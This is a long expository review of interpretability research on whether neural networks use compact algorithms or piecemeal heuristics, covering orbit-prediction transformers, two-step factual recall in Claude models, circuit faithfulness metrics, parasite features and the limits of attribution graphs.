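For the orbit study, the same researchers trained a transformer on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On systems outside the training data, it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, meaning its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in those positions.

In Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is

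F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict this force. After seeing 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the others poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions.

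Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them correct. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that received the true masses and positions, the procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison was not quite even, because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit and the model could therefore learn almost nothing about the mass from the positions. The researchers partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the planets' masses did not matter, and the model failed there too.

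Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "piecemeal heuristics" instead of a compact world model. But the strange formulas describe what the network did after it was fine-tuned to predict forces, not how the original network predicted positions. The original network could have predicted positions without forces, just as Kepler described the orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them.

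Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is meant to measure. They leave the network unchanged and train a linear probe to read physical quantities from its activations. The probe recovered the inverse-square law in their replication of the orbit experiment. Fine-tuning made the deeper layers discard quantities that vary along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass.

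This is a serious objection to treating the wrong formulas as a record of what the model had learned. But a successful probe does not show that the model predicts orbits by calculating forces. The original finding also still has some practical importance, because whatever the network contained did not help it learn about forces from a few examples.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the model's setup. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that neighbouring bins were close together. When they tried to recover the coordinates from the model's token embeddings, the R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points. They argue that a network with such a poor map of space cannot calculate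 distances reliably, let alone forces. However, they measured only the embeddings, and results from Internò and colleagues suggest that later layers may represent distance better.

Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler data, with one planet per system and the same strength of gravity throughout. They used continuous coordinates instead of bins, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that the networks learned to recover from their own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the networks could use.

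| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. With only two positions, it seems to calculate the force. A standard approximation makes the second result easier to understand:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

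The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, bends this path. A network given two positions can compute the first two terms with simple arithmetic, so most of its computation goes into the third.

The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Continuing an ellipse is a compact rule that works for every undisturbed orbit of this kind, rather than a bag of heuristics. It is still a shortcut, because it skips the forces. If the star's mass changed halfway through an orbit, the ellipse rule would stop working, whereas a rule based on forces could be adjusted. Failing to learn Newton's law is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on piecemeal rules.

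We do not know whether the original orbit model also fits ellipses. Even for the new networks, the evidence comes only from linear probes, and the lower-scoring account in each row of the table still reaches about 0.9. A more direct test would change the ellipse that the network represents and check whether the positions it predicts next follow the new curve.

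## Two-step factual questions, where inference and direct association run side by side

A network can make the same prediction for an undisturbed orbit by fitting an ellipse or by calculating a force. Similarly, a model can answer a two-step factual question in more than one way. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or its training text may have mentioned Dallas and Austin together so often that "Dallas" and "capital" are enough to produce "Austin".

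*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats each relation as a function, which makes the difference easy to write down. The two-step route computes

state(Dallas) = Texas, then capital(Texas) = Austin

The direct route stores one combined relation that leads from Dallas to Austin and has no use for Texas, the middle entity.

The direct route is a shortcut, but it may be exact. A model that had stored the right state capital for every city would never get such a question wrong. The route may also be a heuristic, if any mention of Dallas favours "Austin" regardless of the question. The same link would then favour "Austin" when the question asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas, although the correct answer is Houston. The two-step route is also easier to update. If Texas moved its capital, a model with that route would need one new fact, while a model with only direct links would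 need a new link for every city in Texas.

### Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found both inference and direct association in a single answer. In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin".

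The researchers then tested the graph's predictions on the model itself. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. So the place and the kind of answer come from different parts of the network. But inhibiting the Dallas features cannot separate inference through Texas from a direct association between Dallas and Austin, because both start from those features.

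Replacing the middle entity can show whether the model uses the intermediate step. The researchers traced the same question about Oakland to find features for California. When they returned to the Dallas question, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which a direct association with Dallas cannot explain. Some other replacements, all places that are not U.S. states, needed a stronger injection.

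The swap shows that the model can get from a state to its capital, but not how much each route normally contributes. In an invented example, the two routes together give "Austin" four points, and the table shows what a swap would do if most of them came from one route or the other.

| | Two-step route 3, direct route 1 | Two-step route 1, direct route 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Austin 4 | Austin 4 |
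| California replaces Texas | Sacramento 3, Austin 1 | Austin 3, Sacramento 1 |
| California at four times the strength | Sacramento 12, Austin 1 | Sacramento 4, Austin 3 |

At normal strength, the swap distinguishes the two cases. At four times that strength, it produces "Sacramento" in both, even though the direct route supplied most of the original support in the second. The strength of the swap therefore matters as much as the answer it produces.

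### Spiders and ants in newer models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, tests such swaps on more questions. It uses a "Jacobian lens", which gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to output "spider" at that point or later. Researchers can use the lens to read which words an activation favours, or to swap one word for another without changing the rest of the activation.

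For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the middle entity with a random one of the same kind. The top answer changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

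The direction for "spider" might already contain a little of "8", so swapping it could change the answer without any second step. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the middle entities took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as expected if the model identifies the spider first and then the number of legs.

The failed swaps are harder to interpret. A direct association may have kept the original answer ranked first, or the swap may have changed only part of the model's representation of the middle entity. The success rates therefore don't measure how often these models reason in two steps.

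### A middle entity that is present but unused

Researchers might be able to tell inference from a shortcut by checking whether the middle entity appears inside the model. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a study that did this with Patchscopes, a technique that has a model put its own activations into words. According to the survey, the middle entity appears when the model infers the answer, while questions open to a shortcut "bypass this internal construction entirely".

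Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas and also has the direct connection, so "entirely" is too strong as a general rule. Finding a middle entity in a model also does not show that the model uses it. In the study of Claude 4.5 models, the lens showed the word "Spanish" while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the answer when the model was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language, but when the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish.

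The same study found that even within the representation of a middle entity, most of the content has little effect on the answer. The researchers built a probe direction for each middle entity from other prompts that implied it, then split the direction into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as intended on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the lens part was held fixed. A probe could therefore detect the middle entity very accurately from activity that hardly affects the answer.

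Failing to find the middle entity is also weak evidence, because the tool may have missed it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested the logit lens, an older method that converts intermediate activations into scores for words, on 1,302 factual questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer. When the text named the entity, the lens ranked it among the top ten words in 78 per cent of cases. When the model had to infer the entity, the figure was at most 0.1 per cent in the layers examined. Judged by the lens alone, the model would seem to take a shortcut nearly every time.

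A better test is to check whether changes in the middle entity go together with changes in the answer. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the middle entity is Stevie Wonder. They first checked whether the model recalled Wonder more strongly when the prompt described him than when it described someone else. They then checked whether strengthening that recall made the model use stored information about his mother. For some types of relation, both steps occurred in more than 80 per cent of prompts. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step and only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

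*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* makes a similar comparison after teaching models new facts. If a model has learned that Dallas is now in California, its internal representation of "the state containing Dallas" should come to resemble that of California. With three of the teaching methods, models answered 36 to 45 per cent of the two-step questions when their representation of the middle entity mostly resembled the new one, and 14 to 24 per cent of the others. Pan and colleagues also describe work by Ju and others, who traced many failures of such edits to "shortcut neurons" that link the first entity directly to the last. In the Dallas example, those neurons would still favour Austin after the edit.

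### Questions without a stored answer

Researchers can also remove the shortcut by discarding questions whose first and last entities appear together in the training text, so that a model has had little chance to link them directly. This would exclude the question about Dallas and Austin, which constantly appear together. The filter favours obscure entities, so a fair test must also confirm that the model knows both single facts. Pan and colleagues report that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed direct shortcuts, and conclude that much of the apparent ability to reason is illusory. Two-step inference is the obvious explanation for the performance that remained.

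Invented facts give tighter control, because no training text can have linked them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" about 100,000 individuals. Models usually failed on questions about a held-out group, even when they could separately name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

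Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause in eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on symbolic facts. The networks learned every fact by itself. Some of the facts also appeared in two-step training questions, so the networks had practised combining them, while the others appeared only alone. The researchers then tested new combinations:

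| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Eventually perfect |
| Only seen alone | Practised | Improved later in training |
| Practised | Only seen alone | Near chance |
| Only seen alone | Only seen alone | Near chance |

Success depends only on the second fact. In the Texas example, suppose that a network has seen "the capital of Texas is Austin" only as a separate fact. Its lower layers find Austin from the words, and its upper layers only have to turn that result into an output. In a two-step question, the lower layers are used to find Texas, so the upper layers have to find its capital, which they have never learned to do.

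Several experiments support this account. For single facts, a simple linear map could predict the final layer's activations almost perfectly from those of layer 5, so little reasoning was left for the upper layers. The same kind of map fit much less well for two-step questions. Training the upper layers to work from internal representations of the neglected facts substantially raised accuracy on the failed combinations, even though this training included no two-step questions. The researchers also built a network that shares its weights between the upper and lower layers and runs through them twice, so the weights that find a capital on the first pass can also find one on the second. This network handled all four kinds of combination.

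This could explain why large models sometimes succeed when one of the two facts is real, since ordinary text uses well-known facts in many combinations. It also fits experiments by Biran and others, which Pan and colleagues describe. In those experiments, many failures arose because the model identified the middle entity too late, and feeding later activations back into earlier layers corrected some of these failures.

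A model cannot rely on memorised associations to answer a question about facts that appear only in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the second group was born. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50 per cent of the time, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. No other design the researchers tried was reliable. These models had far less training than the leading commercial ones, but their failure shows that models do not automatically learn the second step when they learn to produce fluent language.

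Models have few stored answers for multi-step arithmetic, but they can use a different kind of shortcut. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Lin and others in which models treated operations as if their order did not matter. For example, if *a* is 5 and *b* is *a* − 2, a model could get the right answer, 3, by subtracting the smaller number from the larger. The same rule gives 3 for 2 − *a*, where the right answer is −3. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the premises, and Pan and colleagues take this as proof that the models had not learned the sequential logic. But shuffling would not affect a rule that ignored order completely, so the models must also have relied on the usual position of the premises.

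Opus 4.5 seems to do better on at least one calculation. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the Jacobian lens showed 21 rising to the top first, then 42, then 49. Activation patching confirmed that these values affected the computation at about the same depths where the lens showed them. However, the expression lists its operations in the order the model has to do them, so it does not repeat the test with shuffled premises.

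### How much each route contributes

The model answered the Dallas question using both two-step reasoning and a direct shortcut, just as it uses two paths to add. Asking which of them produced the answer wrongly assumes that only one did. Queloz and Beckmann expect such combinations in language models generally, and they also argue that pathways can compensate for one another. If so, removing the two-step route might strengthen the direct one, and the experiment would underestimate what the two-step route normally contributes.

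*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) tested whether one route compensates when another is weakened, using facts that change over time, such as which team an athlete played for in a given year. The year can influence the answer by changing how the model represents the athlete, or directly. In four models, weakening the first route did not measurably strengthen the second. Their contributions added up, like the points in the Dallas example. The result shows that researchers can sometimes measure the shares of two routes separately, although neither route here is a heuristic, since both use the year.

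The first route's share of the combined effect differed between questions about sports teams and questions about positions people had held, by 0.29 to 0.44 depending on the model. A finding about one relation may therefore not hold for another, even in the same model.

Nobody has published the shares of inference and direct association for a large set of two-step questions in current models. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Removing them across a wide range of layers reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on 50 two-step questions almost to zero. If direct associations had been enough for most of these questions and had survived the removal, many answers should have stayed correct. But Sonnet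 4.5's accuracy on ordinary trivia also fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, so the removal may have damaged the direct associations too.

Whether a swap works also depends on the kind of entity. In a related test, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words that the prompt named explicitly, and checked whether the model answered about the replacement. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The models may process small numbers differently, or the lens may not capture how they represent them. Until researchers know which, a failed swap on a question whose middle entity is a number is not evidence that the model took a shortcut.

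## How far a circuit explanation can be trusted

A failed swap may mean the model took a shortcut or the tool missed something. Successful experiments are open to similar doubt because their results depend on the prompts, scores, mappings and stand-ins that researchers choose.

### Which prompts and which score

Many of the circuits discussed so far come from prompts that the model answered correctly, which can hide a heuristic. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers column by column but never carries from the units to the tens. If researchers keep only the sums it gets right, none of them will need that carry, and the researchers would mistake a faulty rule for a correct algorithm. To guard against this, they can check whether their explanation predicts the mistakes on the discarded prompts.

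Faithfulness scores also depend on choices that look minor. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested a much-studied circuit that Wang and others had found in GPT-2. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score compares the circuit's preference for the right name with the full model's:

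score = (logit of "Mary" − logit of "John", circuit only) / (the same difference, full model)

Wang and others obtained 87 per cent by setting the components outside the circuit to their averages. This leaves every connection between the circuit's own components in place, including connections outside their explanation. When Miller and colleagues cut those connections too, the typical score rose well above 100 per cent. This means that the omitted parts normally make the right answer less likely, so the circuit leaves out part of what the model does. Inserting activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, and some combinations of choices produced scores below zero, which means that the circuit alone made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

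A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of per cent on some individual prompts, so a good average can come from errors that cancel out.

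Other circuits have equally odd faithfulness scores. A score of 1 means that a circuit matches the full model, but *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit in the small model Pythia-70m and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. Adding more features moved the scores towards 1 slowly and unevenly.

These disagreements can persist even when researchers know what program a model runs. Miller and colleagues showed this with small transformers that other researchers had compiled directly from known programs. One of these transformers calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x, and one of its connections carries only the position of each character. If researchers ablate that connection by setting it to zero, the position is lost, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. It doesn't count if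 they ablate it by inserting its activation from another text, which changes nothing because the positions are the same in every text. Automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this transformer because researchers had compared their results with the wrong one of these two circuits. When the search and the reference circuit used the same type of ablation, all three methods found the right circuit perfectly.

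This suggests that different ablations test for different things. In the example with John and Mary, zero ablation tests for the parts that make the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation tests for the parts that determine which name it produces. Similarly, the arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B explains only which number the model produces, not why it produces a number at all. That narrow scope is reasonable, but the circuit's high average faithfulness does not show that it explains every sum equally well.

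### Many explanations for one small network

Even a circuit with a perfect score may be one of many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network so small that they could test every possible circuit. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

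One study ran each part of a neural network as though it were a complete network, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. It then found an average of 535.8 consistent ways per circuit to interpret the neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, or 45,543 interpretations in total.

An invented neuron shows how one set of activations can fit several gates. Researchers have to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1, and the choice of threshold changes the gate:

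| Inputs | Activation | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate | | OR | Copy of first input | AND |

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One can compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". There are 56 ways to compute it with formulas of limited depth. The researchers tried two of these and searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm. Interchange interventions, which swap activations, therefore could not show which of the two algorithms the network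 used.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training a network of fixed size to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

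These counts probably overstate the disagreement between explanations. Many of the circuits may differ only by a superfluous connection, and XOR has just four input combinations, so the explanations have little to account for. Choosing the simplest explanation would eliminate some, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that it would leave only one, or that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They also consider the view that explanations need only predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. Physicists, for instance, accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic entities but make the same predictions.

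Accepting several explanations is reasonable when they make the same predictions for every input and intervention, but an algorithm and a bag of heuristics usually do not. The carrying program and the rule list gave different answers to three-digit sums and made different mistakes when damaged. Having several explanations is therefore a problem mainly when researchers have not yet run an experiment that would distinguish them, which is still the case for some of the competing accounts of addition.

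### Mappings that do the work themselves

The carry test described at the start assumed that researchers could identify which group of activations represents the carry. But the carry might be spread over many neurons, so researchers train a mapping that converts the activations into new coordinates, one or more of which should represent the carry. They then swap the values of those coordinates between two sums and convert the results back into activations.

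If the mapping is flexible enough, it can pass this test for a network that has no carry. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
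3. At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

A network that adds like the rule list can pass the carry test because a complicated mapping can do the arithmetic. By the second condition, the network's activations during 31 + 42 still identify both numbers, so the mapping can work out the carry from them and store it in a separate coordinate. When a researcher changes that coordinate from 0 to 1, the mapping can convert the result into activations that produce 83. Such activations exist by the third condition.

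The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found some by training on examples. For the task with John and Mary, they tested whether models matched an algorithm that records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, untrained Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, which suggests that even the fifth condition is not needed in practice. Two small trained models that could not do the task also matched the algorithm, but less closely.

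Restricting the mapping to linear functions makes the test informative again. As a Pythia model with 410 million parameters learned the task, the linear match improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy and became nearly perfect only at the end of training. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, the relevant variables were easier to find in the early layers with linear mappings, but this difference disappeared with flexible mappings. Testing on new material is another safeguard. The learned mapping failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

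But nobody has shown that networks must store information linearly. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which mappings one allows. They argue that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for, particularly whether it helps predict how the network generalises. They add that, at the time of writing, nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. The helix is not an obvious exception, because the curve along which numbers lie occupies a flat subspace that a linear mapping can find.

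### A carry that the model does not use

Linear mappings have problems of their own. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B and found a linear mapping that seemed to locate a carry. In their example, they take the supposed carry from 18 + 11, which has no carry from the units, and insert it while the model is computing 27 + 64, which has one. If the model used the inserted carry, it would answer 81 instead of 91.

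The trick can be reproduced with two numbers. Suppose that the activations contain a number d, which is 1 when there is a carry and −1 when there is not, and that the model ignores d when it adds. They also contain a number s, normally 0, which is added to the answer. A linear mapping can turn d and s into two new coordinates:

u = d

v = s − 5d

For 27 + 64, u is 1 and v is −5. The researcher inserts u = −1 from the other sum and leaves v unchanged. Converting back gives s − 5 × (−1) = −5, so s is −10. The answer therefore falls from 91 to 81. If both sums have a carry, or neither does, u stays the same and so does the answer. The result looks exactly like the effect of a carry, even though only the mapping connects d to s.

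Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. If the 5 in the example were a 3, the false carry would be worth six instead of ten. They did much the same in the real model, using the difference between sums with and without carries to shift answers by amounts other than ten. In a smaller model, they used the gender of a sentence's subject to change the verb from singular to plural, although gender doesn't affect verb number in English.

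The researchers also removed the two dimensions that the mapping used in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1 per cent. Changing the supposed carry was therefore enough to change the answer, but the model could add almost as accurately without it. The researchers note that other parts of a model can compensate for a removal, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not rely on those dimensions.

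This matters for any claim that rests mainly on successful swaps, including the finding that language models compare quantities using a number difference and a unit difference. A successful swap shows that researchers can control the answer through certain directions. To help establish whether the model itself uses those directions, researchers can remove them and check whether the same method can also be made to find an absurd rule. Simpler mappings reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. Mappings that only rotate the activations could not locate a carry in Llama-3.1-8B, but Sutter and colleagues proved that, under stricter conditions, these mappings can also produce parasite features.

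### What attribution graphs leave out

The replacement model used to build an attribution graph often disagrees with the original model about the next token, and Ameisen and colleagues measured this disagreement only on text where the original had predicted correctly. The replacement model's errors can build up from layer to layer. Correction terms make its outputs match the original's, but these terms have no incoming arrows in the graph. If one contributes heavily to an answer, researchers know that the explanation is missing something but cannot trace it further.

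The graphs also show what information the attention heads moved from one token to another, but not why the heads attended to those tokens. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", the word "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which their method does not explain. A heuristic such as "look at the most recent name" could operate entirely through attention, and the graph would show only its result.

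An algorithm prunes the graph before anyone reads it. With the usual settings, this removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20 per cent. That trade-off is worthwhile if a few strong paths produce the answer. But in a bag of heuristics, many weak contributions may matter together, and pruning is most likely to remove these. A simple graph is therefore poor evidence that the model itself uses only a few steps.

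The best way to address these concerns is to test the graph on the original model, as the Anthropic researchers did when they replaced Texas with California and got "Sacramento". Such tests can confirm the paths in a graph but cannot reveal missing ones. Caution is also warranted because the researchers estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples presumably come mostly from that quarter, and behaviour that is easy to trace may have a simpler structure than the rest.

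### Who names the parts

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. To make it readable, researchers usually group similar features by hand and name each group, for example "Texas". This grouping relies on the same kind of judgement as defining the families of rules for arithmetic neurons, where a neuron could match only a rule that someone had thought of.

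In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features using their descriptions. By automated measures, the groups were as interpretable as those made by people. For two-step questions about capitals, the method produced a group for the middle entity in 97 of 100 prompts.

Automating the grouping saves a lot of work and makes it easier to repeat. But the researchers knew which middle entity to expect, so the test does not show how well the method would work on an unfamiliar mechanism. A language model trained on human writing may also tend to use the same familiar categories as people. A better way to check a category is to use it to predict the effect of an intervention, then compare that prediction with one from a different grouping. Better names for the arithmetic neurons that matched a rule would still not explain what the unmatched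 neurons do.

### One step of a longer answer

Most of the circuits discussed so far explain a single forward pass, in which the model predicts one token. Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and each new token can depend on all the earlier ones. A finding about one pass may therefore reveal little about how the model reaches its answer overall.

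Suppose a model adds long numbers by writing out each column and its carry. Each pass adds two digits and perhaps a carry of one, so there are 200 possible cases, and the model might store a separate answer for each. A researcher who examined one pass would find a look-up table, but the model as a whole would be following the carrying method, which works for numbers of any length. Conversely, each pass may carry out its step exactly while the written reasoning follows a poor plan.

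Researchers also cannot rely on a model's written explanation of its method, since Claude 3.5 Haiku described a carrying step that did not appear in its attribution graph. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected tokens of a model's written reasoning and builds a compact graph for each sentence. This is a step towards checking the reasoning against the computation, but a full account of the answer would also have to explain how one sentence affects the computation in the next.

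The computation that circuit analysis requires is another obstacle. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs to judge whether code written by a language model is correct. It traces Gemma-2-2B-IT, a Google model with roughly two billion parameters, and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, or about 90 English words. In Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, which are newer and commercial, researchers instead read, swapped and removed words that the models represented on the way to an answer. This reveals some of the intermediate steps, but not a circuit that accounts for the whole answer.

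### What a claim of heuristics must show

To show that a model gets its answers from heuristics, researchers need evidence of five kinds:

1. Sufficiency: the proposed heuristics still produce the model's answers when researchers ablate everything else. This should hold for more than one kind of ablation, and for individual prompts as well as on average.
2. Necessity: the answers fail without the heuristics. Because heuristics can back each other up, researchers may have to remove several at once and check whether other parts compensate.
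3. Specificity: removing one heuristic mainly affects the inputs it covers, and changes the answers in the way its rule implies. For instance, an addition model that loses its range rules should still get the last digit right.
4. Comparison with a rival algorithm: researchers try to explain the same network with the best compact procedure they can find, give both explanations equally flexible mappings, and run an experiment on which the two disagree.
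5. Prediction on new inputs: before testing the model on unfamiliar inputs, researchers use the heuristics to predict which ones it will get wrong and what wrong answers it will give.

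## What circuits add to behavioural tests

Collecting all five kinds of evidence takes a lot of work, and the last kind, predicting errors on new inputs, requires a behavioural test anyway. Researchers could skip the circuit and test the model on more inputs, including harder ones. Whether circuit analysis is worth the effort depends on what it can reveal that such tests cannot.

### The argument for looking inside

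The usual argument for studying a model's circuits has three premises. Any finite set of tests is compatible with many mechanisms, those mechanisms give different answers on some untested inputs, and researchers can use internal evidence to identify which mechanism a model uses. If all three are true, researchers can learn something about a model's future behaviour from its circuits that they could not learn from its past answers.

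The first premise is hard to deny, since the carrying program, the rule list and the table of stored sums agree on all 8,100 two-digit sums. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a more extreme case, a machine that can hold a conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length in advance, and the machine finds each reply by looking up what both sides have typed so far. It would pass any test that fits into the hour. Block argued that it would still have no intelligence of its own, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

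No real model could be such a machine, because the table would be too large. Even a table of all sums of two ten-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries, or about ten billion for each parameter in Llama3-8B. If a model of that size got a random sample of these sums right, we could rule out a complete table without looking inside the model. But we couldn't rule out a collection of heuristics, because it would take up much less space.

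Millière and Buckner argue that behaviour alone cannot settle what language models are capable of, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers. One of their examples is the ability to work out what someone else falsely believes. In a 2023 study, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard tests of this ability, but another study found that language models did much worse after small changes to the stories. The standard tests rely on the assumption that whoever passes them solves them roughly as people do, but a model may have seen the stories in its training data. Millière and Buckner add that failures can mislead too, since a model may have an ability and still make mistakes for other reasons.

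The second premise matters mainly for inputs of a new kind. If a model passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on less than about 0.3 per cent of inputs chosen in the same way, whatever its mechanism. This bound does not cover inputs chosen differently. Some mechanisms also produce the same outputs throughout the domain that matters. Block's machine gives sensible replies for the whole hour, so we would look inside it to understand how it works rather than to predict its replies.

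The third premise is the weakest. Researchers can also run only a finite number of interventions, and several explanations can fit all the results, as they did for the tiny network that computed XOR. However, interventions can distinguish between mechanisms that ordinary inputs cannot. For example, the carrying program and the rule list make very different mistakes when a part of each is removed. For small networks, researchers can sometimes also use the weights to prove a claim about every input.

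### Tests that expose heuristics

Behavioural tests can reveal a lot if they target a particular heuristic. The best-known example is *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), in which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard training data, a second sentence made up entirely of words from the first usually does follow. A model could therefore do well by checking for shared words and ignoring the grammar.

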